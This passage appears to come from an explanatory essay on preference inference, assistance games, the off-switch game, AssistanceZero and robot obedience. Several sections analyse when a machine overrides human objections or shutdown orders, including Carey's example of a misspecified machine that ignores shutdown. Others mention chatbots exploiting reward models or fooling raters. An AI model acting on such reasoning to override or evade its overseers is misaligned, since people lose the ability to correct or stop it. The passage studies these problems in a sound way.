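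| What she wants | How she chooses | Should the controller heat the room? |
|---|---|---|
| A warm room | Picks what gets it | Yes |
| A cold room | Picks what prevents it | No |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit | It makes no difference |
| To act exactly as she does | Picks what achieves it | It makes no difference |

The last two explanations are absurd, yet among the shortest. In every explanation, running the planner on the reward function produces the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. The absurd explanations are just that program plus a line or two. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude them.

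The second row reverses both the preference and the rationality of the first. If p(R) is what planner p does with reward function R, then the reversed planner −p treats every reward function as its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R). It follows that −p(−R) = p(R), so the two explanations predict the same choice in every situation. The same holds for the formula with β, because (−β) × (−value) equals β × value. Reversing an explanation adds only a couple of minus signs, so favouring the simpler explanation hardly helps to distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite.

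### Testing the argument

"Hardly" still allows a small difference in complexity, and a small difference can matter. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a program's probability, so if the minus signs took five bits, the prior would favour the sensible explanation by 32 to 1. But this advantage depends on the programming language. In a language whose basic operation picks the worst option, the sensible explanation would need the extra signs. Choosing the language that favours the sensible explanation amounts to assuming that people tend to pursue what they want.

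It is less certain that simplicity favours the absurd explanations. The sensible explanation would have to be clearly more complex than the shortest one, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture and support only informally. A sensible explanation has to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and judgements about which behaviour is irrational vary between cultures and even within one person. This shows that a sensible explanation is complex, but not that it is more complex than the behaviour it explains. If behaviour comes from wants and imperfect planning, the shortest program that produces it may contain both. The explanation that she wants nothing would then be that program plus a line, so simplicity would slightly favour the sensible explanation.

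One could also object that the same reasoning would stop physicists from separating the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions. But physicists can test their theories by prediction, whereas a controller that predicts every complaint perfectly must still decide which part of the explanation to treat as the preferences it should satisfy. The objection also doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, which is about as simple as the sensible one, however complex that is.

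Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people infer each other's wants fairly well in ordinary life, and they conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. In their example, a poker player, Alice, calls with a hand that only one unlikely holding could beat, although her opponent, Bob, is betting confidently. She may want the money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, even though the two aims are opposite. Inspecting her reasoning could show which is right, but only if the observer knew what each part of it represented.

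Asking Alice what she wants doesn't solve the problem, because her answer is also behaviour that needs explaining. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, nonetheless rejects the conclusion that nobody can know anything about preferences. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences are enough for a system to make sense of everything people have written on the subject. In his pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few examples to separate them. The dummy thermostats make the pessimistic scenario plausible, since nobody can tell from a service log whether the dial corrected a mistaken feeling of cold or met a real wish for control.

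### Assumptions that break the tie

Several assumptions could let us infer preferences from complaints. Jeon and colleagues make the first one listed below by taking β to be positive. Armstrong proposes labelling examples of bias, and Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's essay, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of.

| Added assumption | What it helps to settle | How it can be false |
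|---|---|---|
| People pick the better option more often than the worse one | Rules out the reversed explanation | Misleading labels make people press the wrong button |
| Complaining has no value apart from the response it gets | Rules out enjoyment of complaining | A tenant wants a record for a rent dispute |
| Preferences stay the same while conditions change | Lets experiments show how complaints respond to temperature | People get used to the cold |
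| An expert's checks are right, and the checked cases resemble the rest | Gives the complaint rates in cold and fine rooms directly | The technician visits only in the afternoon |
| People in the same room make independent mistakes, and most are usually right | Gives each person's reliability without an expert | They talk to each other or share a false belief |
| Certain labelled examples really are biases | Helps to separate mistakes from wants | The designer labels an inconvenient preference a bias |
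| Actions and approval reflect the same preferences but different biases | Shows which differences come from bias | The same bias affects both |

The first assumption is easy to make, and nearly every system makes it. It rules out the reversed tenant but doesn't settle whether a tenant who complains nine days in ten is cold or enjoys complaining. Expert checks provide more information, which is why platforms that handle user flags have used them as a reference point. But even these checks assume that the expert knows what is too cold for that particular tenant.

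### How wrong the behaviour model can be

None of these assumptions will be exactly true, so it matters how much a small error in them distorts the inferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested this with simulated people who had known biases. The observer's inferences were far worse when it used the β formula for everyone than when it modelled the biases correctly. In one case, a person who plans only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further away. An observer using the β formula assumes that she considered both and concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. A controller could make the same mistake about the tenant who agreed to a cooler night setting and complains at six in the morning.

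*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) compares the standard behaviour models mathematically. A model in which people always choose optimally tolerates no departure from its assumptions, while the β formula tolerates many, which is a good reason to allow for people's mistakes. But no standard model tolerates a wrong assumption about how heavily people discount the future or what their actions lead to. For example, a controller designed on the assumption that a complaint brings heat will misinterpret a complaint from a tenant who knows that it brings a technician next Tuesday.

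*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still working out what to do. If an observer knows only that a person's average regret will shrink towards zero, it can infer her preferred action in each situation but not how she ranks the other actions. The β formula recovers more because it assumes that worse mistakes are rarer, so how often she makes each mistake indicates how strong her preferences are. If that assumption is false, the inferred strengths are unreliable.

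Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that when actions vary continuously, a behaviour model can be almost exactly right and still lead to a badly wrong reward function. The proof depends on people deviating from the model at precisely the actions the observer happened to record, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. But they also proved that, under a further condition, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the behaviour model, so improving the model reduces the worst case. In their experiments, which included people playing a lunar-landing game, small errors in the model didn't produce large errors in the reward.

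The condition, roughly, is that once a strengthening preference has made an action less attractive, strengthening it further doesn't make the action attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate got better. Complaints can break this condition. A tenant who minds the cold a little may stay silent, and one who minds it more may press the button. One who minds it most may have given up on the button and spend her evenings elsewhere, and her silence looks the same as a comfortable tenant's.

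## Assistance games: the off switch and the Minecraft builder

A model of how people complain tells a system what to believe after a complaint, but not what to do while it is still unsure. An assistance game covers both. It is a model in which a person and a machine share one goal that only the person knows at the start. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined it formally under the name in their title. A game has six parts:

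- the states s that the world can be in
- the actions open to the person and those open to the machine
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a set of possible preferences θ, with a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that scores what the person (H) and the machine (R) do
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ
- a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less

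Only the person observes θ, but both the person and the machine know how likely each θ was at the start. At every step they both see the state, choose their actions, see each other's choice and receive the same reward. The best pair of strategies maximises the expected total discounted reward, E[Σ γᵗ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)].

A complaint is one of the person's actions. The machine gets no extra reward when the person doesn't complain, because the reward depends on θ and not on what the person says about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the machine needs to track only the current state and its probabilities for θ, so a complaint affects the machine's choices by changing those probabilities.

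Since the reward is shared, the person also has a reason to teach the machine. In one of their examples, a person makes two items of office supplies, and then a machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, her best choice on her own turn is to make two staples, worth 1.02. A machine that started with every θ equally likely can then infer only that she prefers staples, so it makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the machine infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. People who know that a system is learning from them may likewise complain about a trivial fault to prevent a larger one.

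### Learning a reward and then maximising it

Companies often train chatbots in two stages, as Meta did with hearts. They first fit a reward model to people's feedback, then train the chatbot to maximise the reward that model predicts. Shah and colleagues compared this method with assistance games in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). The main difference is that in an assistance game, a single policy both learns and acts throughout. In the two-stage method, feedback serves as evidence only during the first stage. The chatbot is then trained on a fixed estimate, including its errors, and a new complaint changes nothing until the company retrains the reward model.

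A reward model usually outputs a single score, which doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose an action is worth +10 to the user with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The average is +2, which favours acting. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that a machine needs only the average if it can't learn anything more about the reward. If it can still ask, the average leaves out the 40% chance of harm that makes asking worthwhile.

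Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that two-stage training therefore discourages clarifying questions and rewards deception whenever a chatbot can fool its raters. An assistance game gives the assistant no reward for fooling the person.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which favours the two-stage method, objects that assistance games replace the problem of specifying a reward function with that of specifying a prior over reward functions. It also argues that the optimal solution may be unrealistic, because the best strategy might be for the user to transmit her preferences in a code, and designers can't prescribe how users behave. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) objects that the method needs a model of the person's reward, and that a slightly wrong model can lead to serious harm. An assistance game specifies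 only how a machine should act once somebody has resolved the ambiguities of interpreting behaviour.

### The value of waiting

The off-switch game is a very small assistance game. A machine is considering an action whose value to the person is uncertain. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

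With the probabilities above, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she stops the action in exactly the cases where it would do harm. Now suppose she errs at rate e, whether the action is good or bad. She approves a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

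0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This exceeds 2 as long as e is below 0.4. The machine should therefore defer even to someone who is wrong a third of the time. The tolerance shrinks as the machine becomes surer that the action is good:

| Machine's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting pays if the person's error rate is below |
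|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, the machine should wait for the person's decision if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. If a good action gains 10 but a bad one loses 100, a machine that is 95% sure its action is good gets an average of 4.5 from acting and 9.5 − 14.5e from waiting, where e is the person's error rate. It should therefore defer to a person who errs up to 34% of the time, compared with 5% when the stakes are equal.

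Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result for a person who judges perfectly. Waiting is then never worse than the best alternative, and it is strictly better if the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. They also consider a person who follows a version of the β formula, so that she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the machine's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

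σ² × (how strongly her approval responds to the value) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the machine).

The first term is what the machine gains because her interventions aren't random, and the second is what it would lose if they were, like a lightning strike that cuts the power. The second term is larger in the paper's example of a car driving a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the child's judgement is poor, so the car shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

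In the off-switch simulations, making the machine very unsure of everything to secure its deference made it less useful. It produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and adding more uncertainty reduced that value more when the machine had more actions to choose from.

### When the machine has learned enough

A machine that learns someone's preferences moves down the table by itself. Critics call the result the problem of fully updated deference, meaning that once the machine has learned all it expects to learn from a person, her objections no longer change what it does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. In their game, the machine can learn about the person's preferences only from her use of the switch. A machine with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

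Suppose the machine starts out 60% confident that the action is good, then consults a record of the person's past choices that gives the right answer 95% of the time. The record indicates that the action is good, which raises the odds from 1.5 to 28.5, or a probability of about 97%. The person, who errs 10% of the time independently of the record, then objects. Her objection divides the odds by 9, to about 3.2, or a probability of 76%. Acting still has an expected value of 5.2, so the machine overrides her.

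If the machine's figures are right, it should override her objection, because she is mistaken in about three such cases out of four. A system that can never override an objection must also act on the mistaken ones. But people want an off switch mainly for cases where the figures are wrong, and in those cases the same calculation leads the machine to override a correct objection. The machine can't tell which case it is in by checking the same figures again.

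Hadfield-Menell and colleagues answer that designers should represent uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident machine is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. This is sound advice for errors that designers anticipate, but *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when there is an error they don't anticipate.

In his example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. With probability 0.1, a programmer's mistake has reversed a sign, and the machine calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54 and so always more than 1. The machine still updates its probabilities when the person gives it information about θ, but no value of θ would make it choose the safe action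 or obey an order to shut down. The sign error and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the expected value by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so whatever the person does, she would be better off without the machine.

This machine is uncertain about θ, as the theory recommends, and takes account of what the human tells it, but it is certain about the wrong formula. The theorem about waiting assumes that the machine's probabilities are correct, so it doesn't apply here. Carey chose the error and the size of the loss to make the point, so the example doesn't show how common such faults are. However, he argues that some misspecification is likely in practice, since exact reasoning over every possible set of values is intractable and designers will have to approximate.

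Hard-coding the machine to obey shutdown orders restores a positive value. The person orders the safe action and shuts the machine down if it disobeys. This yields 1 when the machine works and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty machine that can avoid the situations in which the switch works will do so. A large reward for shutting down makes the machine shut down even when it is working properly. A reward exactly equal to what it would have received by continuing leaves the outcome to chance, since even a trivial benefit from avoiding the switch is enough to make it do so. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) generalises earlier results on shutdown resistance to agents that simply maximise expected reward under their beliefs. In its set-up, the reward after shutdown is 0 forever, while some states that people consider catastrophic have a positive reward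 by mistake.

Carey would rather rely on one small, verified module that obeys shutdown orders than on a whole prior being right. That suggests separating ordinary complaints from orders to stop, which the off-switch game combines. A system could treat complaints as evidence that it may discount, but always obey an order to stop. It would then sometimes stop when it shouldn't, but in many settings an unnecessary stop does little harm compared with Carey's loss of 50.

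### Failures without a programming error

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that deference can fail even if the code has no mistakes. His simpler reason is that the machine may misinterpret the human's answer. He adapts an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which an assistant, Rob, considers booking a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Rob always interprets her answer correctly. If he misclassifies her answer at rate e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so an error rate of only 1.3% makes it better to book without asking.

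Neth's other reason is that a machine might not value information at all. Good's theorem, which underlies the argument for waiting, applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and a sophisticated machine might realise that its own updating could go wrong. Neth cites proofs that an agent with any such doubt should refuse free information in some situations. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case can also prefer to avoid evidence because it may mislead them.

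A referee suggested that if machines of this kind are dangerous, perhaps nobody should build them. Neth finds this reasonable but considers it a significant drawback, since many people are sensitive to risk and might want their machines to be too. He refutes the guarantee but doesn't show that refusals would be common. He also notes that nothing in the architecture of current AI models obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility, so it is unclear how closely either the theorem or his objections describe them.

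Other researchers have relaxed the assumption that the person is rational. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update for Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve assistance games that also allows for an irrational person. The assistant in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) infers a person's biases along with her goals. Both methods let designers describe more kinds of people, though the description still has to be roughly right.

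### A person who is still learning what she likes

In all these games the person knows her own preferences from the start. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) drops that assumption. There are several actions, each with an average reward that nobody knows at first. At each step the person suggests an action, the machine takes either that action or a different one, and the person sees the reward. The machine sees only her suggestions.

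If she already knew which action was best and nearly always suggested it, the machine could follow her most frequent suggestion and lose little. While she is still learning, her suggestions are harder to use, because the early ones depend on what she happens to have tried. The paper proves that a machine can still help by trying every action often enough for her to discover which she prefers. It also proves that a machine that wrongly assumes she already knows the best action can fail no matter how long the game lasts, because it may prevent her from ever trying that action.

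The simulation results were consistent with this. The researchers trained neural networks to assist several kinds of simulated learner and measured regret, the reward lost compared with always taking the best action. Assistance reduced regret for most learners when the machine had the right model of how they learned. When the machine assumed that learners already knew their preferences, its assistance could be worse than none.

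A tenant who has always slept in a warm room may complain on the first night at 17 degrees. Her complaint is good evidence that she expects to dislike the cooler room, but weaker evidence that she would still dislike it after a week. If the controller turns the heat back up each time she complains, she will never find out whether she would get used to it, and the controller will have no evidence either way. This is a reason to discount early complaints about anything unfamiliar, but someone could use the same reasoning to justify a controller that leaves her cold for a month.

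The paper's first author later reviewed it in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*. The author still supports the main idea, that people often learn their preferences by experience and that a system should allow for this. But the author thinks the setting may be too simple to be interesting, says it isn't obvious how to build the idea into practical algorithms, and wishes the paper had tested it on real human data. The author has also come to think that assistance games in general were too hard to apply to large models, and that few researchers built on them for that reason.

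That describes most of the programme's first decade, but work has continued. In a theoretical paper, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games, in which the assistant observes only the person's actions. The largest practical test so far is AssistanceZero.

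### An assistant that doesn't know what it is building

Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game inside a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The person sees a blueprint of a house, but the assistant doesn't. Each correct placement or removal of a block adds 1 to their shared reward, and each mistaken removal subtracts 1. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20.

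Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns by trial and error. The assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and the clearest signal in the rewards was to leave the blocks alone. Cursor's Composer learned to put off risky edits for a similar reason. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, with some extra guidance, raised the share of the house it built to 7%. But they warn that this reward could be dangerous, because an assistant might stop the person from doing work that it could get credit for.

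AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. At each turn during training:

1. The network reads the history of the session and predicts the probability of each block type at every location in the finished house. It also predicts the person's next action.
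2. The search simulates possible sequences of actions, using the predictions to stand in for the person's responses.
3. It scores each sequence by its expected reward, averaged over the possible houses.
4. The assistant chooses an action that scored well, observes what the person does and starts again.

To see how a correction works here, suppose the assistant thinks there is a 30% chance that the top row of a wall shouldn't be there. Removing a block from it is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so it does nothing. The person then removes one block. If people do this 20 times as often when a row is wrong as when it is right, the probability that the row is wrong rises to about 90%. Removing each remaining block is now worth about 0.8, and the assistant clears the row. (The numbers are invented, but the trained assistant did behave this way.)

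The assistant never receives a figure like 20 directly. The network learns what actions imply by practising with a simulated person on houses whose blueprints the training program knows. The assistant's interpretation of a correction therefore depends on how realistic the simulated person is. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models with recordings of five people, who built houses in 18 sessions, half of them with a human helper. Four of the models show the pattern:

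| Model of the person | Error in predicting real actions when building alone (lower is better) | Share of house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Maximises reward, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates the recordings and plans ahead | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The PPO model, which approximates the β formula, predicted people's behaviour worst of all the models. It also built much faster than people do, and assistants trained with the reward-maximising models performed worst overall. The best model of people used a method called piKL, which combines recordings of them with some planning. Laidlaw and colleagues used this model to train the final assistant.

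They compared that assistant with two others. One had learned to predict the person's next action and acted only when confident, much as code-completion tools do. They then trained a copy of it further to imitate an expert human helper, trying 540 combinations of settings to give it a fair chance. All three worked with the simulated person on houses they had not seen in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
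|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three helpers, in varying order. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The two AI assistants' ratings differ widely, though the sample is small.

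The study doesn't compare its assistant with one trained in two stages on human ratings, which is the method assistance games are meant to replace. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that single actions in Minecraft are hard to rate, since more than half are just movements. The results show that an assistance game can work at this scale and that it beats imitation, but they don't show that it beats maximising a learned reward.

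The experiments also did not test mistaken corrections. Participants praised the assistant for removing several wrong blocks after they had removed one or two themselves, but they could see the blueprint, so most of their corrections were probably right. The simulated person was based on recordings of people who could also see the blueprint. An assistant trained on such data had little reason to doubt a correction, and one that trusted every correction completely might have scored just as well. Researchers could test this directly by giving some participants a faulty blueprint, or asking them to remove a few correct blocks, and counting how many more blocks the assistant removed in response.

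Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train chatbots in the same way. One language model would play a user with a task that the assistant doesn't know, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. For programming, the judge could be a set of hidden tests, so the assistant would have a reason to fix bugs even if the user never noticed or complained about them. The assistant should then gain nothing by fooling the user. But training would maximise the judge's score, and a chatbot could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as Composer exploited the gaps in its reward. In Minecraft, the blueprint specifies what the person wanted, but few real users have one.

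## A robot that takes orders from a fallible person

The Minecraft assistant had little reason to doubt a correction. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot whose owner knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. An order that differs from what the robot was about to do is a complaint about its plan, and the paper analyses when the robot should ignore such an order.

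At each step the person orders an action. The robot uses that order and all the earlier ones to estimate her goal, then takes the action with the highest value under that estimate, whether or not she ordered it. Her goal is a list of weights θ on features of the action, such as how long it takes and how much noise it makes. An action's value is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. She chooses orders by the β formula, so she is more likely to order better actions but sometimes orders worse ones. Milli and colleagues call the general model a supervision POMDP, after a standard model of decisions under uncertainty. They mostly analyse a simpler version in which each situation is independent of the last and no action has later consequences.

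They compare robots on two measures:

- Obedience is the probability that the robot carries out the current order.
- Autonomy advantage is the expected value of what the robot does minus the expected value of what the person ordered.

A robot that follows every order has an obedience of 1 and an autonomy advantage of 0. A robot has to disobey some orders to do better than it would by following them all.

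Suppose a robot carries meals from the kitchen of a care home to the dining room, and the cook tells it each day whether to take the short corridor or the long one. The short corridor is worth either 2.2 more to her than the long one, because the meals arrive hot, or 2.2 less, because its floor is uneven and the soup spills. At first the robot treats the two possibilities as equally likely. With β = 1, the cook orders the corridor she prefers 90% of the time, so each order multiplies the odds that she prefers the corridor she ordered by 9.

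For three days she orders the robot to take the short corridor, and the odds that she prefers it rise to 729 to 1. On the fourth day, out of habit, she orders it to take the long one, because builders had closed the short one the week before. The odds fall to 81 to 1, which is still a probability of about 99%, so the robot takes the short corridor anyway and the meals arrive hot. It was right to ignore her slip, and to do so it needed only her earlier orders and an assumption about how often she errs.

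### What the robot gains by disobeying

The paper's ideal robot averages θ over every goal it still considers possible, weighted by probability, and picks the action that scores best under that average. Milli and colleagues prove that the robot's autonomy advantage is at least zero at every step. The ordered action is always among its options, so the robot departs from the order only when it expects another action to be worth more.

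They also prove that the ideal robot is blindly obedient if and only if the person is perfectly rational. If she never errs, her latest order is the best action under every goal the robot still considers possible, so it is also the best on average across those goals. If she does err, the robot eventually learns θ well enough to recognise some of her mistaken orders and disobey them.

In the long run, any robot whose estimate settles on the true θ earns the largest possible advantage and follows only optimal orders. If a cook's orders are right 90% of the time, such a robot ends up obeying her 90% of the time.

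When a person makes more mistakes, the robot can gain more by learning her preferences instead of always obeying, but it learns them more slowly. If the cook is right only 60% of the time, a robot that always obeys her loses an average of 0.88 per trip, compared with 0.22 for the more reliable cook. But each order multiplies the odds in favour of what she ordered by only 1.5. Starting from even odds, the robot needs about 40 trips on average to reach odds of 20 to 1, compared with two or three for the reliable cook.

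These guarantees hold on average over the people the robot's prior describes, but some individuals can be worse off. Suppose 99% of cooks prefer the short corridor, and a robot that knows this works for one of the other 1%. She orders the long corridor three days running. Her first order lowers the robot's odds that she prefers the short one from 99 to 1 to 11 to 1, and her second lowers them to about 1.2 to 1. These odds still favour the short corridor, so the robot overrides both orders and obeys only the third. Its model is correct, but she would have been better off with a robot that simply obeyed.

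The proofs also depend on several assumptions about the person and the task. Her goal has to stay fixed, and the robot has to treat the true goal as possible, so its list of features must include everything she cares about. The ideal robot also has to know how her mistakes arise. If the cook always forgot that the short corridor had reopened, her orders would not fit the β formula, and the robot could mistake her forgetfulness for a preference. In the model, her orders don't depend on what the robot did before, whereas a real cook whose orders had no effect might start to exaggerate them or stop giving them. Disobedience itself carries no penalty, because the reward depends on which corridor the robot took and not on how the cook felt about being overruled.

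### Missing and extra features

Milli and colleagues simulated a robot with 10 actions and 10 features, drawing the weights and the features from normal distributions. Their noise parameter is the inverse of the β used here, so higher values mean a less reliable person, and their setting of 2 corresponds to β = 0.5. At that setting, if one action is better than another by a typical amount (about 3.2), the person orders the better one roughly five times as often.

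The simulated robot used a method that needs less computation than the ideal one. It ignored any prior and took the maximum-likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes the orders so far most probable. With the right features, it got more reward than a blindly obedient robot and approached the maximum advantage, while its obedience fell until it followed only the optimal orders.

The researchers then gave the robot the wrong list of features. When the list included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it should have, but it still gained from its autonomy, and its advantage over blind obedience eventually reached the maximum. When features were missing, it obeyed less than it should have and could leave the person worse off than blind obedience would have.

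A robot that knows fewer features can explain fewer orders. If it knows only one feature of ten actions, the best action is always the one with the most or the least of that feature, depending on the sign of the weight. No weight makes any of the other eight best, so the robot refuses an order for one of them, even if it is the first order it receives. With ten randomly drawn features, each of the ten actions is best under some set of weights. Extra features also let the robot explain more mistaken orders, so it follows more of them while it learns, but this is usually a smaller problem than refusing orders it can't explain.

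The care home example shows how a missing feature can turn a sound inference into a bad one. On the fifth day, a resident is asleep beside the short corridor, and the cook orders the robot to take the long one. One robot has a feature for passing a sleeping resident. Before the order, it gave a 20% chance that the cook minds waking people, with a penalty of 6 for doing so if she does, and it would have taken the short corridor. Her order raises that chance to 69%, so the robot obeys. A second robot lacks the feature and can't distinguish the fifth day from the fourth, so it treats the order as another slip.

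| Day | Resident asleep? | Cook's order | True advantage of the short corridor | Estimate with the sleep feature | Estimate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | Short | +2.2 | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| 4 | No | Long, by mistake | +2.2 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| 5 | Yes | Long, for good reason | −3.8 | −2.1 | +1.8 |

The second robot won't correct itself with experience. If someone is asleep there on a third of days, the cook will order the long corridor on about 39% of days, including the effect of her mistakes. She still orders the short one more often, so over a few months the robot becomes almost certain that she prefers it, and it overrides her every time a resident is asleep. The theorem that the robot never does worse than by obeying doesn't apply here, because the true goal is not among those the robot considers.

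### A test based on first orders

Milli and colleagues suggest a way for the maximum-likelihood robot to detect that it lacks a feature. They prove that this robot follows a person's first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best action. The weights must have an upper limit, or the estimate grows without end. No other robot that acts on an estimate of θ is more obedient to a first order, and the ideal robot can be less obedient if its prior is unfavourable. If the feature list is adequate, the maximum-likelihood robot should refuse few first orders.

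The test uses this property as follows:

1. For an initial period, which lasted ten orders in the experiment, the robot does whatever the person orders.
2. For each of those orders, it calculates the weights it would have estimated if that had been the only order it had received, and checks whether it would have obeyed.
3. If it would have obeyed nearly all of them, it starts acting on its own estimate of her goal.
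4. Otherwise it concludes that its features are probably inadequate and remains obedient.

In the simulations, a robot that ran this test earned more than one that didn't when features were missing, and did just as well when none were. The test compares the orders with what the robot's model allows, so the robot can tell that something is wrong without an outside expert.

But the test would miss the fault in the care home. With two corridors, the robot without the sleep feature can always explain a single order by supposing that the cook prefers the corridor she chose, so it would pass the test and start overriding her. The test could work with a third corridor of medium length. When someone was asleep by the short corridor, the cook would order the medium one, which no preference about length alone makes best. A few such orders among the first ten would show that the robot was missing something.

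Carey describes a worse failure, in which a person repeatedly chooses the better of two actions but a programming error makes the robot record both as the same action. The robot appears to predict her choices perfectly, so it passes the test. When it starts acting for itself, it carries out the worse action every time. If the better action was shutting down, the robot could ignore shutdown orders forever. The test can detect an order that the robot's model can't explain, but not a difference between two orders if the model can't distinguish them.

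### Misjudging the person's reliability

The maximum-likelihood robot still picks the same action when its β is wrong, because it misjudges only how strong the person's preferences are. A wrong β can change the ideal robot's action, because that robot also has a prior over how large the weights are. It relies too much on the orders relative to the prior if it overestimates β, and too little if it underestimates it.

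Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, simulated people who gave feedback of varying quality to a robot that acted on its average estimate of their goal. Overestimating their reliability could do serious damage, while underestimating it did little. A person's mistake makes her true goal look less likely, and a higher assumed β makes this effect stronger. A robot that assumes too high a β can therefore rule out her true goal after a single mistake.

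Ghosal and colleagues recommend measuring β or, failing that, erring towards a low value. To measure it, they gave each person a few goals that the robot already knew, collected feedback on those goals, and chose the β that fitted best. Because the robot knew the goals, it could see how often the person's feedback departed from them. Using the measured β improved learning even when people's mistakes were systematic rather than random, though the method assumes that people are as careful with an assigned goal as with their own.

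A low β also has a disadvantage for a robot that takes orders. Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the cook prefers the short corridor, and she orders it to take the long one. If it assumes she is right 90% of the time, the probability that she prefers the short one falls to 31%, and it obeys. If it assumes she is right only 70% of the time, the probability is still 63%, and it overrides her. Underestimating a person's reliability makes the robot less likely to overreact to her mistakes, but also more likely to override a justified order that goes against its prior.

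A robot can tolerate a wrong β, but this tolerance doesn't extend to errors about the discount rate or about what the person's actions lead to. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that even a tiny error in either can make a robot infer a goal nearly unrelated to the true one. This is a worst case over all possible goals, so it doesn't show that such bad inferences are common. But the problem can't appear in Milli and colleagues' simpler model, because each situation in it is independent of the others.

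They conclude that designers should aim in the long term for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but that for now robots should err towards obedience and towards having too many features rather than too few.

### Machines that see a danger the person can't

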